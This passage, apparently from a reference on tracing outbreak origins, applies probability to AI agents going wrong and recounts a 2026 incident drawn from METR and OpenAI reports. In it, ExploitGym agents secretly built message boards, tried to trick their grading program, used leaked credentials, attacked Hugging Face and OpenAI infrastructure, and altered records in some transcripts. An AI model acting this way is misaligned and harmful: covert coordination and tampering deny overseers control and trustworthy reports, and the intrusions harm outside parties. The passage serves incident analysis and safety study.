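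The investigator needs a prior for how often agents go wrong by themselves. Suppose each agent does so independently with probability $p$. Adding up the likelihoods for the chain gives

$$\frac{P(\text{two origins}\mid Q)}{P(\text{one origin}\mid Q)} = 2.5\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $p$ is 0.2%, a single origin is about 200 times as likely as two. If $p$ is 10%, the probability of a single origin falls to about 76%, taking into account the possibility of three or more origins.

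Origins are easier to count in a chain because separate origins would usually leave separate clusters of compromised agents. If the map and snapshot are complete and agents never recover, there were at least as many origins as there are separate clusters. In a fully connected group, the compromised agents always form a single cluster. For a given number of compromised agents, every snapshot is equally likely however many origins there were, so the investigator can conclude only that there were no more origins than compromised agents.

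### A thousand copies of one model

Several copies of one AI model may start the same behaviour without any contact, because they have the same training and often receive nearly the same instructions. By contrast, different people rarely invent the same rumour on the same day.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies and each has a 0.2% chance of starting some unwanted behaviour. The expected number of origins is $1{,}000 \times 0.002 = 2$. The chance of no origin is $0.998^{1000}$, or 13.5%, the chance of exactly one is 27%, and the chance of at least two is 59%. An investigator who has already seen the behaviour can rule out there being no origin, which raises the chance of exactly one to 31%. That chance would reach 95% only if each copy's chance of starting the behaviour were about 0.01% or less.

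This calculation treats the copies as independent, but a shared input could affect them all. Suppose that in one run out of 50, a broken task gives every copy a 10% chance of misbehaving, and that in the other runs no copy misbehaves. The average rate is still 0.2% and the expected number of origins is still two, but 98% of runs have no origins and the rest have about 100 each. A low average rate is therefore weak evidence that an outbreak had only one source.

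A poisoned page has a similar effect. If 50 agents read it and each has a 4% chance of following it, the expected number of sources is again two, although the page is the only entry point.

The best way to tell spread from a common cause is to look at copies that had no contact with the others. If 5% of isolated copies misbehave and 40% of otherwise identical connected copies do, contact probably accounts for about seven eighths of the cases in the connected group. If both rates are 40%, there may be no spread to trace through the network.

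### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many found a way to leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the internal store from which they installed software packages. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

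These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI's own technical report covers a longer period. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on May 12 needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, and in early July their heavy use made it crash. OpenAI replaced it on July 6 and, by its own account, erased the old messages. The tests resumed the next day.

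Many of the ExploitGym tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. By 17:00 on July 8 (all times are UTC), some were communicating through a new board. At about 23:00, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, unaware of the first board, posted a request for help in a different part of Artifactory. This second board became the main one, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it.

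The agents mostly wanted to trick the automated program they believed would check their work. At about 08:00 on July 9, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might help, and asked whether anybody had login credentials. About a day later, an agent called 38148c found working credentials on the public internet and posted them. METR puts the number of credentials at two and OpenAI puts it at 14.

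Early on July 11, agent 38148c also found the first way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. Another agent reproduced the result, and hundreds soon switched to attacking Hugging Face. At about 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 became the first to run its own commands on the company's servers. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped abruptly early the next day, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

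OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20. Its investigation began with an alarm on July 19, triggered by agents that were by then breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. As with an index case in an epidemic, these agents were not the ones that had started the outbreak.

### Who started it

The two reports support several answers, depending on what "it" means.

| What began | Agent | When |
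|---|---|---|
| Agents writing files to Artifactory | Unnamed | April 20 |
| Notes asking other agents for help | Unnamed, in a training run | May 12 |
| The first known board after the July 6 replacement | Unnamed | By 17:00 on July 8 |
| The main board | PHASEONE10841 | About 23:00 on July 8 |
| The search for Hugging Face credentials | PHASEONE10841 | About 08:00 on July 9 |
| Access with working credentials | 38148c | About 09:40 on July 10 |
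| The first successful exploit against Hugging Face | 38148c | About 04:40 on July 11 |
| Running commands on Hugging Face's servers | JAN183411 | About 16:00 on July 11 |

For the main board, OpenAI dates the first message written by creating a directory to 16:01 on July 8, seven hours earlier than METR does. Both reports may be right, because METR says PHASEONE10841 discovered that it could create directories about seven hours before it used one to send a message. The entry at 16:01 could have been one of its early experiments.

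For the attack itself, 38148c comes closest to this reference's definition of a source. Its exploit turned a minor project into the main activity on the board. After 38148c showed that the exploit worked, the share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. But 38148c was looking for credentials because PHASEONE10841 had asked for them, so it was the source of the method and a relay for the goal.

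PHASEONE10841 is the best candidate for the origin of the main board, but removing it might have changed little because another board already existed and agents had built similar ones since May. Removing 38148c might have delayed the attack, but hundreds of other agents had similar aims and might have found another way in.

The most active agent would have been a poor guess for the origin. On July 9, PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a newly arrived agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This successor organised several large projects and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that led back to it. Yet it had not founded the board and was not one of the main coordinators of the attack.

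A snapshot would have been almost useless because every agent could read the main board, so the network resembled a fully connected group. If the 700 attackers had been equally likely sources, the best guess would have been right 0.14% of the time, and a list would have needed 630 names to have a 90% chance of including the source. The clustering test would have failed too. METR could answer the question only because it had the messages and the transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning.

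The transcripts sometimes show whether an agent copied an idea or had it independently. On July 9, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created its own mailbox because the main list had become too long. In its reasoning, it described this as a new convention, and METR believes it had not taken the idea from the first agent. Several hours after that, a third agent inspected an existing mailbox and copied the design. Judged by their dates alone, the three mailboxes would look like one idea spreading.

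### Gaps in the inquiry

OpenAI limited the inquiry to events from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first notes in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. Within those dates, METR saw only one transcript from before the July 6 replacement and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing from that period.

METR checked how complete its data were for July 7 to 13 by searching the transcripts for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. But many transcripts had gaps, often because an agent's computing environment had reset, so METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The data left out most of the first unnamed board.

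METR first worked with about 285 transcripts, which contained roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack, and thought that "PHASEONE" was the name of a stage in a project. It learned that the word referred to agents, including the founder of the main board and its successor, only when it had about 1,300 transcripts.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from the moments when an agent happened to see the clock. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. However, these checks came disproportionately from periods with many known times, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. The order of the main events is fairly reliable because most are hours apart. When two agents had the same idea within minutes of each other, the estimated times may not show which had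 it first.

METR had three people and six days to study more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so it delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes didn't notice for a while, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR saw no sign that they lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Agents had also altered records in about 7% of the transcripts, although METR found only small-scale changes.

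Another limitation is that METR studied only agents that had used the board, which makes it harder to tell spread from a common cause. Tens of thousands of other agents ran during the same week, and without comparing the two groups, one can't tell how much the board increased cheating. The agents that were already trying hardest to cheat were also the most likely to find the board.

### Shared tasks and shared training

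The agents had at least two causes in common besides the board, one of which was the set of tasks. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This suggests that many agents came to the board with the same problem and had already started looking for a way around it.

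METR's analysis of the attack supports the same conclusion. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an AI classifier labelled 97 as seeking information about the scoring program or access to it. It labelled only 25 as joining because another agent assigned them work or as part of a division of labour. METR did not check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, a shared goal explains much of why the agents joined, and the news on the board explains why they joined within hours of one another.

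Training was the other common cause. The research model was partly trained while the earlier board existed. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. OpenAI believes this grew out of teaching models to collaborate through an approved tool, and that training then reinforced it.

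The events of early July support this explanation. OpenAI erased the old messages on July 6, but agents built two new boards within about a day of the restart, apparently independently. If nothing survived the erasure, the agents could not have got the idea from an old note. They must have brought the tendency with them or developed it in response to the same impossible tasks and shared store. In that case, no agent in the July network was the source of the message boards.

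This evidence can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the tasks. A proper test would give the same tasks to versions of the model trained with and without access to a board. METR could not run this test because training was outside the scope of its inquiry and it had no access to the research model. OpenAI has since deactivated that model, which also makes it harder to replay the incident with one agent removed.

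One later experiment shows that a shared cause can matter more than any single agent. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in public products, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. In the example of 1,000 copies, removing one agent would leave the chance of at least one origin at 86%, while cutting the rate by a factor of 100 would lower it to 2%.
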